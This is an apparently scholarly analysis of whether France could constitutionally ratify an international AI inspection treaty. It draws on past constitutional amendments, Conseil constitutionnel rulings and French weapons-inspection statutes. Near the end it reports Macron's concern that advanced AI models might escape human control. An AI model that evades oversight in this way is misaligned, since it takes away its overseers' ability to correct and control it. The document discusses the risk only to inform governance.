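Congress can accept or reject the text but cannot change it. Vibration's *Une révision constitutionnelle peut-elle attendre quinze ans avant d'être adoptée ?* (2026) explains that the Constitution sets no deadline between the votes of the two houses and the vote in Congress. A bill on budget deficits that both houses passed in 2011 could still go to Congress today.

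### How long the six amendments took

The table counts from the Conseil's decision to the date of the constitutional statute.

| Treaty | Conflict found | Amendment | Time | What France added | Vote in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maastricht | 9 April 1992 | 25 June 1992 | 11 weeks | A new title on Europe, including Articles 88-1 and 88-2 | 592 to 73 |
| Amsterdam | 31 December 1997 | 25 January 1999 | Almost 13 months | More powers in Article 88-2 | 758 to 111 |
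| International Criminal Court | 22 January 1999 | 8 July 1999 | 5½ months | Article 53-2 | 858 to 6 |
| European Constitution | 19 November 2004 | 1 March 2005 | Just over 3 months | A reference to the treaty in Article 88-1 | 730 to 66 |
| UN death-penalty protocol | 13 October 2005 | 23 February 2007 | 16 months | Article 66-1, banning the death penalty | 828 to 26 |
| Lisbon | 20 December 2007 | 4 February 2008 | Under 7 weeks | A reference to the new treaty in Article 88-1 | 560 to 181 |

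How long an amendment takes seems to depend on how much the President wants the treaty and whether anything else is waiting for Congress, which voted on the death penalty amendment (Article 66-1) on the same day as two others. The difficulty of writing the amendment matters little. Article 66-1 is a single sentence but took the longest, while the Lisbon amendment dealt with four kinds of conflict and was the fastest.

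The Lisbon vote was the closest. Most Socialists were among the 152 who abstained, but the amendment would have passed with 24 votes to spare even if all 152 had voted against it. None of the six amendments came close to failing in Congress, partly because Presidents don't usually convene it unless they expect to win.

### How free the amending power is

Opponents of the Maastricht treaty did not accept that the amendment of June 1992 had solved the problem. On 14 August, about seventy senators referred the treaty to the Conseil constitutionnel again, using a right that the same amendment had just given them. They included Gérard Larcher, now president of the Sénat, and Yves Guéna, who later sat on the Conseil and opposed the Amsterdam treaty there. The Conseil rejected all their arguments in *Decision no. 92-312 DC of 2 September 1992* (1992).

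The Conseil first had to decide whether it could review the same treaty twice. Under Article 62, its decisions and the reasons on which they rest bind everyone. A second review is therefore possible only if the treaty still conflicts with the Constitution after the amendment, or if the amendment has itself created a new conflict. Otherwise, clauses that the Conseil cleared the first time stay cleared. If it approved the reporting duties in an AI inspection treaty but objected to the inspections, a later referral could only be about whether the amendment had dealt with the inspections or had created a new conflict.

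The senators also argued that the treaty could no longer take effect, because every signatory had to ratify it and Danish voters had rejected it on 2 June. The Conseil answered that a treaty can come before it from the moment France signs until a French law authorises ratification, whatever happens in other countries.

They mainly complained that Parliament had added new articles on Europe without changing the old ones, including Article 3, which still reserved the vote for French nationals, and the articles on the powers of Parliament. The Conseil replied that the amending power is "sovereign". It can repeal, change or add to the Constitution as it sees fit, and a new article can make an exception to an old one without mentioning it.

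The Conseil did list some limits. France cannot amend the Constitution while the presidency is vacant, while the President is using emergency powers under Article 16, or while the country's territory is under attack. No amendment may abolish the republican form of government. But in 2003 the Conseil ruled that it has no power to review amendments, so no court enforces these limits. The ban on amending during an emergency could still delay an AI inspection treaty. If governments agreed on one in response to a disaster that had led the French President to take emergency powers, France would have to wait until those powers ended before it could amend the Constitution and ratify.

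The senators also objected to the wording of the article on municipal elections (Article 88-3), under which France "may" grant the vote to other Europeans, while the treaty obliged it to. The Conseil held that "may" merely lifted the constitutional barrier. Because the article referred to the terms of the treaty, the French organic law applying it had to follow the Community's detailed rules, which did not exist yet. By the same reasoning, an amendment that allowed AI inspections "in accordance with" a treaty might tie France's implementing statute to rules that the agency had not yet written.

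### Naming the powers or only the treaty

The 1992 decision gave the drafters of later amendments a lot of freedom, which they have used in different ways. The 1992 version of Article 88-2 named the treaty, by its date, and the powers France agreed to transfer, which were those needed for monetary union and common rules on external borders. Anyone reading it could see what France was giving up, but it soon became outdated because it did not cover the Amsterdam treaty.

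For the International Criminal Court, the government chose a much shorter text. Under Article 53-2, the Republic "may recognise the jurisdiction" of the Court as provided for by the treaty signed on 18 July 1998. The article doesn't mention immunity, amnesties or the prosecutor's investigations, the three subjects on which the Conseil had found a conflict with the Constitution. The government's bill, Jospin and Guigou (1999), *Projet de loi constitutionnelle*, discusses in two pages those conflicts and why France should overcome them, but doesn't explain why the government preferred general wording.

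In his report to the Assemblée nationale, Vidalies explained why the government chose a single article. Amending the Constitution point by point was possible for immunity, though delicate, because the Conseil had named the three articles that stood in the way. The other two conflicts concerned the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty, and there was no existing article to correct. They would have required a new article in any case, so the government wrote one that covered all three conflicts.

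This would apply to an AI inspection treaty too. If the Conseil objected to inspectors working without French officials, it would probably rely on the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty, so Parliament would have to add a new article to the Constitution rather than rewrite an existing one.

The government wrote "may recognise" in Article 53-2 because "recognises" would have mixed the amendment with the authorisation to ratify, which Article 54 keeps separate, and would have taken the decision to ratify away from the President. It chose "jurisdiction" over the more natural "competence" (*compétence*) because, Vidalies explains, "competence" would have covered immunities, amnesties and time limits but not the prosecutor's right to investigate in France without French judicial authorities. An amendment that let France accept the "competence" of an AI agency might, for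 the same reason, fail to cover what its inspectors do inside a data centre.

In committee, the deputy Richard Cazenave objected that the formula was imperfect because it referred to a text outside the French constitutional order. He also did not want it read as advance approval of every annex or protocol that the parties might add later. Vidalies answered the first point by noting that Articles 88-2 and 88-3 already referred to a treaty, and that a general formula was hard to avoid when the Conseil had objected on grounds of sovereignty. On the second, his report largely agrees with Cazenave. Because Article 53-2 gives the date of the treaty, it seems to cover only the 1998 text, and any later change that raised a constitutional problem would need a new constitutional amendment. The report applies this even to changes that the parties had already planned, such as a definition of the crime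 of aggression, which they adopted in 2010.

Vidalies may have been too strict. The 1998 treaty contains its own amendment rules, and one can argue that a Constitution that permits the treaty permits those rules too. The Conseil gave this argument some support in 1992 when it accepted, in its reasoning on Article 88-3, that Community rules adopted later could bind France. But those rules only filled in details of a right that the treaty had already created. The argument would be much harder to make for a new crime or a new kind of inspection.

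So the short formula saves work when France first ratifies a treaty, but it doesn't clearly save any later. France has still used it for European treaties since 2005. The amendments for the European Constitution and the Lisbon Treaty each named a treaty and allowed France to take part in the Union on its terms, without listing powers. The death-penalty amendment used a third method. It mentioned no treaty and instead changed the French rule, so that the treaty no longer required anything the Constitution did not already require. That works for a ban, but it is hard to see how it could work for a treaty whose purpose is to let outsiders in.

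An AI inspection treaty would probably change often. The constitutional amendment could include a phrase such as "and the annexes adopted under it", which would address Cazenave's fear by making the approval of later annexes explicit. But Parliament might well refuse to approve annexes that have not yet been written.

### When the voters authorise ratification

After an amendment, voters can authorise ratification instead of Parliament. Article 11 lets the President put the authorising statute to a referendum if the treaty would affect how French institutions work "without being contrary to the Constitution". President Mitterrand did so for Maastricht, and 51% of voters said yes on 20 September 1992.

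After the polls closed that evening, more than sixty deputies referred the statute to the Conseil under Article 61. Pierre Mazeaud led the list, which also included Jean-Louis Debré; both later became president of the Conseil. In decision 92-313 DC, the Conseil ruled that it had no jurisdiction. It has only the powers that the Constitution or an organic law gives it, and Article 61 does not specify whether "statutes" include those adopted by the people. The Conseil held that the article does not cover statutes adopted by referendum, because they are "the direct expression of national sovereignty". It added that the Constitution provides for no step between the people's vote and promulgation, and that the organic law on the Conseil refers only to statutes adopted by Parliament.

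Deputies who oppose a treaty must therefore act before the vote. If a President put an AI inspection treaty to a referendum, Article 54 would be their only way to bring the treaty itself to the Conseil, and they would lose it once the voters approved the statute.

### Two treaties France never ratified

Amending the Constitution does not guarantee ratification. Parliament amended it in March 2005 so that France could ratify the European Constitution, but on 29 May almost 55% of voters rejected that treaty. The amendment had added a sentence to Article 88-1 providing that France "may" take part in the Union under the treaty. The sentence stayed there until the Lisbon amendment replaced it nearly three years later, but it caused no problem because it only permitted France to take part.

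France did not adopt the constitutional amendment it needed to ratify the languages Charter. It signed the Charter on 7 May 1999, and President Chirac referred it to the Conseil two weeks later. On 15 June, in decision 99-412 DC, the Conseil found two conflicts with the Constitution. The Charter undermined the indivisibility of the Republic, equality before the law and the unity of the French people by giving specific rights to "groups" of speakers within "territories". It also recognised a right to use a language other than French in public life, although Article 2 makes French the language of the Republic. Both conflicts were in the general part of the Charter, which every party had to accept. The Conseil accepted all 39 practical commitments that France had chosen from the Charter's list, and most of these matched what France already did.

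Parliament added the sentence about French to Article 2 in June 1992, in the amendment that allowed France to ratify the Maastricht Treaty. Seven years later, that sentence helped to block another treaty.

Prime Minister Jospin asked Chirac to start an amendment for the Charter, but Chirac refused. A government bill needs both of them, so the attempt went no further. In 2008 Parliament added Article 75-1, which recognises regional languages as part of France's heritage, but the Conseil ruled in 2011 that it creates no right anyone can rely on in court. The Assemblée passed an amendment in January 2014 by 361 votes to 149. The government then drafted its own bill, which allowed ratification together with a declaration that the Charter gave no rights to groups. The Conseil d'État advised against it in 2015 because the declaration contradicted the Charter. The Sénat rejected the bill that October,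 by 179 votes to 155, without examining its articles.

The Charter stalled despite having a majority in one house and the support of several governments. An AI inspection treaty could stall in the same way, and the Sénat's veto makes this likely whenever the two houses have different majorities.

### The dispute over Article 11

France will elect a President in April and May 2027, and one of the main issues is whether a President can amend the Constitution without Parliament. Marine Le Pen, the candidate of the far-right Rassemblement national (RN), wants to hold a referendum on a constitutional amendment on immigration soon after taking office. According to Boursorama's *En révisant la Constitution par référendum* (2026), her text has 14 articles and would also end the primacy of EU law over French law. The RN hopes to win a majority in the Assemblée, but the right and centre will still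 control the Sénat and could block the text under Article 89. Le Pen would therefore use Article 11, which allows the President to put a bill on "the organisation of the public authorities" directly to the people.

Her legal argument rests on the precedent of 1962, when Charles de Gaulle used Article 11 to introduce the direct election of the President, which remains in force. He tried again in 1969 and lost. Bilger, in *De Gaulle*, recalls that some lawyers thought this practice had created a "constitutional custom", and that even Mitterrand accepted Article 11 as a second way to amend the Constitution. Causeur's *Immigration*, an opinion piece, argues that because sovereignty belongs to the people, they can settle any constitutional question as long as the republican form of government survives.

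Richard Ferrand, president of the Conseil since March 2025, rejected all this in a podcast released on 9 October 2026. He said that amending by Article 11 "doesn't exist" and that there was no debate to be had. According to Boursorama, he argued that Article 89 sets out how to amend the Constitution, and that 25 amendments show the procedure works. He also said that the Conseil told de Gaulle unofficially in 1962 that his referendum was unconstitutional, but was then only four years old, and that it has since given itself the power to review the decree that calls a referendum.

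In practice, the Conseil's power to act before a vote matters most, because decision 92-313 DC leaves it with nothing to review afterwards. Since 2000 it has accepted challenges to decrees calling referendums, and the constitutional lawyer Anne-Charlène Bezzina expects that it would annul a decree that used Article 11 to amend the Constitution. Schoettl (2026), in *Réviser la Constitution en s'en remettant au peuple*, agrees that the Conseil would stop such a plan well before anyone voted. Jordan Bardella, the RN's president, has called that prospect an extremely serious "coup de force".

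Le Pen responded on 14 October that Ferrand should leave office. LCP's *Référendum* reports that she accused him of breaking his duty of neutrality by ruling on a question that might come before the Conseil. Two days later, according to Entrevue's *Richard Ferrand menacé de destitution* (2026), parliamentarians from the RN and its ally the UDR asked the Conseil to declare that he had automatically resigned. They relied on the 1958 ordinance on the Conseil, which forbids its members to take public positions on matters it has decided or may have to decide.

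On 26 October, the Conseil rejected the request for Richard Ferrand's resignation in a letter from Alain Juppé, its oldest member. According to Journal du Net's *Le Conseil constitutionnel rejette la demande de démission de Richard Ferrand*, Juppé wrote that the request had no constitutional basis, because only the Conseil itself can find that a member has resigned. He also wrote that Ferrand had merely described current law, under which Article 89 is the only way to amend the Constitution, and that Article 60 makes the Conseil responsible for the regularity of referendums.

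The first part seems sound, but the second is weaker because it assumes the answer to the question in dispute. In *Marine Le Pen demande la démission de Richard Ferrand* (David, 2026), several constitutional scholars said that Ferrand had taken sides on a point of law that has been open for more than sixty years. Others saw the RN's request for his resignation as an attempt to destabilise the Conseil. On 12 November, 110 academics declared that amending the Constitution by Article 11 would be irregular, whichever candidate tried it (Barbarit, 2026, *Révision de la Constitution*).

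Ferrand has the better argument on the text. If Article 11 could be used to amend the Constitution, a President could always avoid the Sénat's veto, and Article 89 would be effectively optional. Article 11 also lets voters authorise ratification only of a treaty that is not contrary to the Constitution, a condition that would make little sense if the same referendum could change the Constitution. A President who wanted to use Article 11 to remove a conflict between the Constitution and an AI inspection treaty would therefore have an even weaker argument than Le Pen has on immigration. But Article 11 was used to amend the Constitution in 1962, and nobody knows whether the Conseil would stop a newly elected President from doing so again.

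### Retailleau's proposals and the votes in Parliament

Bruno Retailleau, the candidate of the right-wing party Les Républicains (LR), accepts that he would need to amend the Constitution first. *Présidentielle 2027* (Barbarit, 2026) reports that he wants to allow referendums on "any legislative question". He also wants the President to be able to ask the people to overrule the Conseil when it strikes down a statute that Parliament has passed. He defends this on democratic grounds, and *Bruno Retailleau a-t-il trouvé la clé pour déverrouiller l'impuissance politique française ?* (Schoettl, 2026) cites a poll in which 80% of respondents wanted a referendum in such cases. Ferrand compared the idea to letting the fans vote when the referee makes a bad call. Bezzina objects that the Constitution would no longer bind the legislature, so no freedom would be guaranteed.

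For treaties, the effect would depend on the wording. A finding of incompatibility under Article 54 does not strike down a statute, so ratification would probably still require a constitutional amendment. But if the Conseil used Article 61 to strike down a statute authorising ratification, voters might be able to restore the statute by a simple majority.

President Emmanuel Macron has also been considering a constitutional amendment. Boursorama's *Droite et RN prêts à soutenir un projet de règle d'or budgétaire* (2026) describes a plan to convene Congress in January 2027 on the budget rule that both houses passed in 2011. Under the fiscal treaty of 2012, states were to adopt this kind of rule, preferably in their constitutions, but France avoided putting it in its own. *Réunion du Congrès pour la règle d'or* (Jacquot, 2026) reports that on 26 November Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu called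 himself "intellectually favourable" but said that nobody had made a decision.

The plan gives a rough idea of the votes available for any amendment. A specialist quoted in Linternaute's *Règle d'or* thought the result would be within about twenty votes of the three-fifths threshold if the whole centre and right voted yes and the RN and its allies abstained. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Règle d'or budgétaire* (2026) is more pessimistic and argues that even the support of the RN, LR and the President's camp would not guarantee passage until the left has taken a position. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, because if the centre and right come that close while the RN abstains, they should pass the amendment comfortably with the RN's votes.

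An AI inspection treaty would divide Parliament differently from a budget rule. The RN wants to reduce the power of international rules over France, so it would be more likely to vote against the amendment than to abstain. The centre and right would then need many votes from the left. If the RN won a majority in the Assemblée in 2027, it could stop the amendment there, before Congress met.

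## 1993 to 2016: the weapons inspections France has accepted

Foreign inspectors have worked in France under arms-control treaties for decades, and France has never amended its Constitution to let them in. The Conseil has never ruled on these treaties under Article 54. France's acceptance of them shows only what its governments and Parliaments thought the Constitution allowed, and the Conseil remains free to disagree. The treaties are still the best evidence of how France would organise an AI inspection, because Parliament has already had to decide who may enter a private site and what they may take away.

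### Russian inspectors at Toulon

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, limits tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. *Rapport n° 347* (Golliet, 1993), a report to the Sénat, lists 19 inspections in France between August and November 1992, 14 of them by Russian teams. Eighteen were of declared military sites, which France could not refuse to open. The other, at Toulon, was a challenge inspection, in which the visiting team chooses any area of up to 65 square kilometres and can ask to see private buildings there. French officials warned the Russians that they could not enter any site the state did not own, because no French statute provided for it.

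Golliet explained that France needed one because property is a constitutional freedom, which only Parliament can restrict, and because Article 66 of the Constitution, which makes the courts the guardians of individual liberty, calls for a judge's involvement. Under the 1993 bill, an owner who agreed to the visit could attend it and ask the head of the French escort team to classify part of the site as a "sensitive point", for instance to protect an industrial secret. If the owner refused or nobody could reach them, the president of the local civil court had two hours to decide whether the request complied with the treaty. The owner could not appeal the decision but could sue for damages later.

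Golliet treated the inspections as a question of property, not of sovereignty. The treaty made this easier because it let France refuse any challenge inspection. Golliet pointed out, however, that a state that refused would be in an awkward position when it wanted to inspect others.

Some of the treaty's other protections would not carry over to AI. Escorts could keep inspectors out of any building whose entrance was less than two metres wide, presumably because a tank could not fit through it. AI chips can be moved through much narrower entrances.

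### A chemical inspection from arrival to departure

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in Paris in January 1993, bans the production, storage and use of chemical weapons and created an international organisation with its own inspectors. Penne (1994), in *Rapport n° 118*, told the Sénat that French law would have to allow some intrusions on private property and adapt its rules on defence and industrial secrets. It would also have to define the powers of foreign inspectors acting for an international organisation. Penne thought a statute could do all this and did not suggest a constitutional amendment.

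France ratified the convention in 1995, and Parliament passed the statute on 17 June 1998. The statute is now part of the Defence Code (*Code de la défense*), whose December 2012 text describes each stage of an inspection.

Most visits are to chemical plants that France has declared. But any state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. France has no right to refuse, though the organisation's executive council can stop an abusive inspection.

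French escorts meet the inspectors where they enter the country and stay with them until they leave. The organisation appoints the inspectors, but the French authorities must also approve them. The head of the escort team checks that the inspectors' instruments match approved models and that their communications equipment keeps information confidential. In a challenge inspection, the French side has 12 hours from the inspectors' arrival to begin recording every vehicle that leaves the area.

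A challenge inspection of private premises cannot begin until the president of the local civil court, or a judge delegated by the court president, authorises it, even if the occupier has no objection. The judge checks the inspectors' mandate, everyone's credentials and whether the request complies with the convention. The order names each person who may enter, and a police officer attends and reports back. For an ordinary visit to a declared plant, the French authorities need a judge's authorisation only if the occupier refuses or they cannot reach anyone who can consent.

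Inside the plant, the French side does much of the work. The operator or an escort takes any photographs the inspectors ask for, once the head of the escort team has confirmed they are necessary. They also normally take the samples while the inspectors watch, but the inspectors may do so themselves if the operator and the head of the escort team agree. The inspectors analyse samples on site and can send them to an outside laboratory only if the head of the escort team does not object. This arrangement comes close to the Conseil's 1980 rule for criminal cases, under which French authorities must carry out the acts themselves.

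An escort must be present whenever an inspector interviews a member of staff, and the operator can ask to attend. If the escort objects to a question, the employee must not answer until the head of the escort team has decided. These rules avoid the Conseil's 1999 objection to the International Criminal Court's prosecutor, who could act alone. But an engineer who wanted to reveal a hidden programme would have to do it in front of a French official who could order silence. This could matter even more in an AI inspection, since an undeclared training run may leave few physical traces and staff may be the best source of evidence.

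The code protects secrets through a method called managed access. With the agreement of the head of the escort team, the occupier of a site under challenge inspection can close off areas to protect confidential information unrelated to the mandate. The head of the team can also forbid an instrument that would reveal too much, or keep documents at the plant as long as inspectors can consult them later. In return, the head must do everything reasonably possible to offer the inspectors another way of checking compliance. Data centres could use similar methods, for example by letting inspectors read training logs on the company's own machines without taking copies.

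The convention leaves room for these French rules. Its annex on verification requires a state under challenge inspection to give the greatest possible access, "taking into account any constitutional obligations it may have" on property rights, searches and seizures. The annex also bars states from using this clause to hide a breach. An AI inspection treaty could include the clause almost word for word. This would probably answer most objections based on occupiers' rights, but not objections about who decides on inspections.

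Anyone who obstructs an inspection faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, and a court can close the establishment involved.

Penne doubted that the system would catch a state determined to cheat. He noted that 12 hours seemed enough to convert a military production line to civilian use, and that a state could gain up to 72 hours by disputing the boundaries of the area. He also feared that states would interpret "unrelated" information broadly to hide evidence. All three problems would be worse for AI, since a developer could delete files or move a model's weights abroad within minutes. The French rules on challenge inspections were also not tested in the convention's first 25 years, because no state requested such an inspection.

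### What a nuclear power lets others check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons must accept these inspections. France is one of five states that the treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, so it has no such duty. *Rapport n° 621* (Del Picchia, 2013) describes France's 1978 agreement with the IAEA and Euratom, the European atomic energy community, as a voluntary offer.

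In 1998 France signed an Additional Protocol that gives the IAEA more information and wider access, to help it detect secret nuclear activities in states without nuclear weapons. Inspectors who visit a French company under the protocol check its work with partners in those states or its imports from them, rather than France's own nuclear weapons programme.

*Loi no 2016-113 du 5 février 2016* (2016) sets out how such a visit works. The IAEA must give the French authorities at least 24 hours' notice. Inspectors need both the IAEA's authorisation and French approval, and a French escort team accompanies them. They may enter places closed to the public between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., or at any time while work is going on. The head of the escort team tells the occupier in writing what the visit is for, and the occupier or a representative attends.

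What inspectors may do depends on where they are. At a site that a company has declared, either because of its work with a state without nuclear weapons or in response to certain questions about imports, they may look around, take environmental samples, measure radiation and examine relevant production and shipping records. They need French permission to take photographs or videos. Elsewhere in France, the IAEA must propose the area and the French authorities must accept it. Inspectors may then take environmental samples there, but they may use other methods only if the French authorities have approved and published them.

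France can also limit access to protect defence interests, industrial and commercial information, personal privacy and the safety of the site. It must also withhold information that could help others make nuclear weapons. The head of the escort team makes sure inspectors see nothing unrelated to their request.

If an occupier refuses a visit, the French authorities can ask the president of the local civil court to authorise it, and the judge can do so without hearing the occupier first. Obstructing a visit that the judge has authorised carries up to two years in prison and a fine of €200,000. As the statute is worded, refusing the inspectors before the judge has ruled does not seem to be an offence.

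The official record of the visit cannot be used against the company or its staff in a criminal prosecution. This separates the inspection from a criminal investigation, which would help a government argue that the Conseil's 1999 objection to acts carried out without French *judicial* authorities does not apply. An AI inspection statute could include the same rule, though prosecutors would then have to collect their own evidence.

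The statute came long after the protocol, which took effect on 30 April 2004, according to a 2016 debate in the Assemblée nationale. The government submitted a bill to the Sénat in the 2006–2007 session, the Sénat passed it in 2013 and the Assemblée passed it in January 2016. In the meantime, France sent the IAEA the required information. Del Picchia thought a statute was needed to give legal certainty to the inspectors' wider right of access, especially to private places. According to an Assemblée nationale report on the bill, the IAEA had not yet used the protocol's extra access in France, although there had been several exercises.

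So the nuclear example is a weaker precedent than it looks. For most of the period nobody could have forced an unwilling company to admit inspectors, and inspections under the protocol do not check France's own conduct. An AI inspection treaty would have to check it if France, which has at least one leading AI developer, accepted limits on training. The other parties would probably not give France the veto over inspection locations that it has under the protocol.

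### An inspection by majority vote

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. France ratified it in April 1998, but the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and several, including the United States and China, have not.

Once in force, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would let any party request an on-site inspection after a suspicious event. Its 51-member Executive Council would have 96 hours to decide, and the inspection would go ahead if at least 30 members voted for it. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for 60 days, or longer with the Council's approval. The treaty repeats the chemical convention's clause on constitutional obligations and lets the inspected state protect its national security interests.

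An international body could therefore send inspectors to French territory against France's vote. France ratified the test-ban treaty three months after the Conseil's decision on the Treaty of Amsterdam, in which the Conseil objected to majority voting on asylum and immigration. If defence matters at least as much to sovereignty as asylum, the test-ban treaty seems to raise the same question, but the Conseil never reviewed it.

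The test-ban treaty could be distinguished from the European treaties in two ways. Its Executive Council would only order inspections to establish facts, whereas the European institutions could make law, and France would keep control over access to its secrets. These distinctions are reasonable, but the Conseil has not drawn them. Supporters of an AI agency that ordered inspections by majority vote could therefore cite the test-ban treaty as an example of what France has ratified, but not as proof that such votes are constitutional.

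### Why nobody asked the Conseil

Parliamentarians could have referred the chemical convention, the test-ban treaty or the Additional Protocol to the Conseil, since all three came after the 1992 amendment that allowed such referrals. The three implementing statutes could also have gone to the Conseil under Article 61. The *Journal officiel* lists the parliamentary stages of the 2016 statute and mentions no decision by the Conseil.

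One explanation is that hardly anyone objected. The Assemblée nationale debated the 1998 chemical weapons bill under its simplified procedure. In the Sénat, the law committee examined the parts on access to premises and on penalties, as the contents of Amoudry's *Rapport n° 254* show. Parliament focused its legal attention on the rights of occupiers, as it had in 1993.

The Conseil d'État must have advised on the ratification bills, and its opinions would be valuable evidence. Its opinion on the chemical convention dates from 1994 at the latest, so the 25-year confidentiality period should have ended by 2019. A deputy preparing for an AI inspection treaty could ask the archives for the opinion.

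Supporters of an AI inspection treaty can argue that the Conseil would be reluctant to adopt reasoning that made three decades of weapons inspections look unconstitutional. This argument is strongest if the treaty keeps the same safeguards, with French escorts throughout and a French judge when an occupier refuses. It does not help a treaty that drops either safeguard. The lack of a challenge to the earlier treaties is also weak evidence that they are constitutional. The conflict over the Genocide Convention went unnoticed for a long time, and disarmament treaties are popular enough that deputies may never have looked for a problem.

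### Private premises and trade secrets

The protection of private premises is the most important constitutional right that inspections affect. In decision 83-164 DC of 1983, the Conseil struck down new search powers for tax officials, partly because the text did not expressly require the judge to check in practice whether each request was justified.

The inspection statutes give the judge a narrower task. Under the chemical weapons rules, the judge checks whether the paperwork is in order and the request complies with the convention, but not whether the suspicion behind the request is reasonable. That may be enough for an inspection that is not meant to find evidence of a crime, but it would be a weaker safeguard in an AI inspection treaty whose findings could lead to prosecution.

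The Conseil also expects people to be able to challenge a search afterwards. In decision 2014-387 QPC, it struck down a power to search workplaces for undeclared labour. A judge had to authorise each search, but an employer who was not prosecuted could not contest the judge's order or how officials had carried out the search. The 2016 nuclear statute does better, because it uses a civil procedure that lets the occupier ask the judge to withdraw the order. The 1993 rules, which left the owner only a claim for damages, would be harder to defend today. The Defence Code's chapter on chemical weapons mentions no appeal.

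French law has no standard model of entry rights for drafters to copy. A study by the Conseil d'État (2021) found that officials' rights to enter private places vary more widely than differences in purpose and safeguards can justify.

Companies can also rely on freedom of enterprise, which the Conseil derives from Article 4 of the 1789 Declaration. Parliament may restrict it in the public interest, but not disproportionately. In decision 2016-741 DC, the Conseil struck down a duty on large companies to publish tax and business figures for each country, because competitors could work out essential parts of their strategy. The weapons inspection statutes avoid this problem by giving information to inspectors under confidentiality rules. An AI inspectorate that published detailed findings about a developer's training methods would be much harder to defend against this objection than one that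 published only whether the developer had kept to the limits.

Confidentiality depends on the inspectors, however. The 2016 statute makes it an offence for the French escort team to reveal protected information, but the offence does not cover IAEA inspectors. Inspectors under the chemical convention have a duty of confidentiality, but they also have diplomatic-style immunities. If a developer's model weights leaked after an inspection, it might have nobody to sue in France.

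### Classified sites

Some data centres will hold military systems, and defence secrecy has its own constitutional backing. In the leading case, relatives of victims of a 2002 bombing in Karachi that killed French naval engineers complained that secrecy rules obstructed the judicial investigation. In *Decision no. 2011-192 QPC of 10 November 2011* (2011), the Conseil held that defence secrecy helps to safeguard the nation's fundamental interests, including its independence. Parliament must balance it against the right to a fair trial, the right to go to court and the search for offenders.

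The law then had two main systems for places with defence secrets. Under the first, the Prime Minister lists places that *contain* classified material. A magistrate can search them without prior permission, but only with the chair of an independent commission on defence secrets, or the chair's representative, present. Only people from the commission may look at classified items, which they seal and keep while the authorities decide whether to declassify them. The law also punishes anyone who hides unclassified material in such a place to protect it from a search. The Conseil accepted this system.

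The second system let the Prime Minister classify the place itself, for five years at a time. A magistrate could then search it only if the administration temporarily declassified it. The Conseil struck this down because it put a whole area, and any evidence in it, beyond the reach of the courts unless the administration agreed.

The ruling protects French magistrates, so foreign inspectors could not rely on it to demand entry. A French government could therefore probably keep them out of a classified computing site, as the nuclear statute already allows it to limit access in the interests of national defence. If an AI inspection treaty required France to open such sites, deputies could cite the ruling against it, because the Conseil linked defence secrecy to the independence of the nation.

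The system the Conseil accepted suggests a compromise in which an independent French body would examine the classified machines and tell the inspectors whether the machines comply with the treaty. The other parties would have to trust that body's findings, and they might not do so for the computers that worry them most.

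## 2025 and 2026: an AI inspection treaty put to the test

Researchers have worked out the contents of an AI inspection treaty in more detail than governments have. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the fullest texts, written by four staff members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than humans. It contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

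Their draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. Some models in use in 2025 had been trained with more. A run of more than 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered facility, where a technical agency continuously monitors what the chips are doing. The agency can use resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power readings and devices that let the coalition switch chips off remotely. If the United States and China agree that some other site looks suspicious, the host state has 24 hours to let inspectors in.

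France could not ratify this draft without amending its constitution. The United States and China are the only initial members of the governing council, and together they can change the treaty for all parties. In 2007 the Conseil objected to a clause that let EU governments, including France's, unanimously change a voting rule without French ratification. It would object more strongly to a clause that let two foreign governments rewrite the whole treaty.

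*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a slower route to an international AI agency. Trial visits to data centres come only in its fifth phase, because states find inspections politically hard to accept. The IAEA itself did not have a model inspection agreement until thirteen years after its founding. Inspectors would visit only the largest clusters and might check only a random sample of chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring.

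Remote monitoring cannot yet replace visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concluded that many of the ideal technical solutions are not feasible yet, but that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), states could start inspecting data centres now, although inspections take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. To help fill that gap, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras like the IAEA's, which inspectors would check on site, and design checks to ensure that data centres are not built with hidden rooms. The most practical method today therefore brings foreign officials onto French soil, a matter on which the Conseil has been strict.

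### The French position

On 25 September 2026, during a joint appearance with Pope Leo XIV, President Macron called for an "international organisation" on AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). 24 Chasa's *Макрон иска създаване на международна организация за контрол на изкуствения интелект* reports that he wanted to keep the best models from escaping control or ending up in the hands of a few people who would decide for all of humanity. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the left-wing presidential candidate, supported the idea. The Socialist leader Olivier Faure instead suggested regular meetings of experts and heads of state, like those on climate change, and a French agency to test AI systems before they are sold.

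Macron then met government leaders, researchers and the heads of AI companies. The resulting declaration of 9 November, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need "tangible and immediate results". Under the commitments summarised in ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories will set up a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and developers will let qualified independent experts evaluate theirs. Governments also plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

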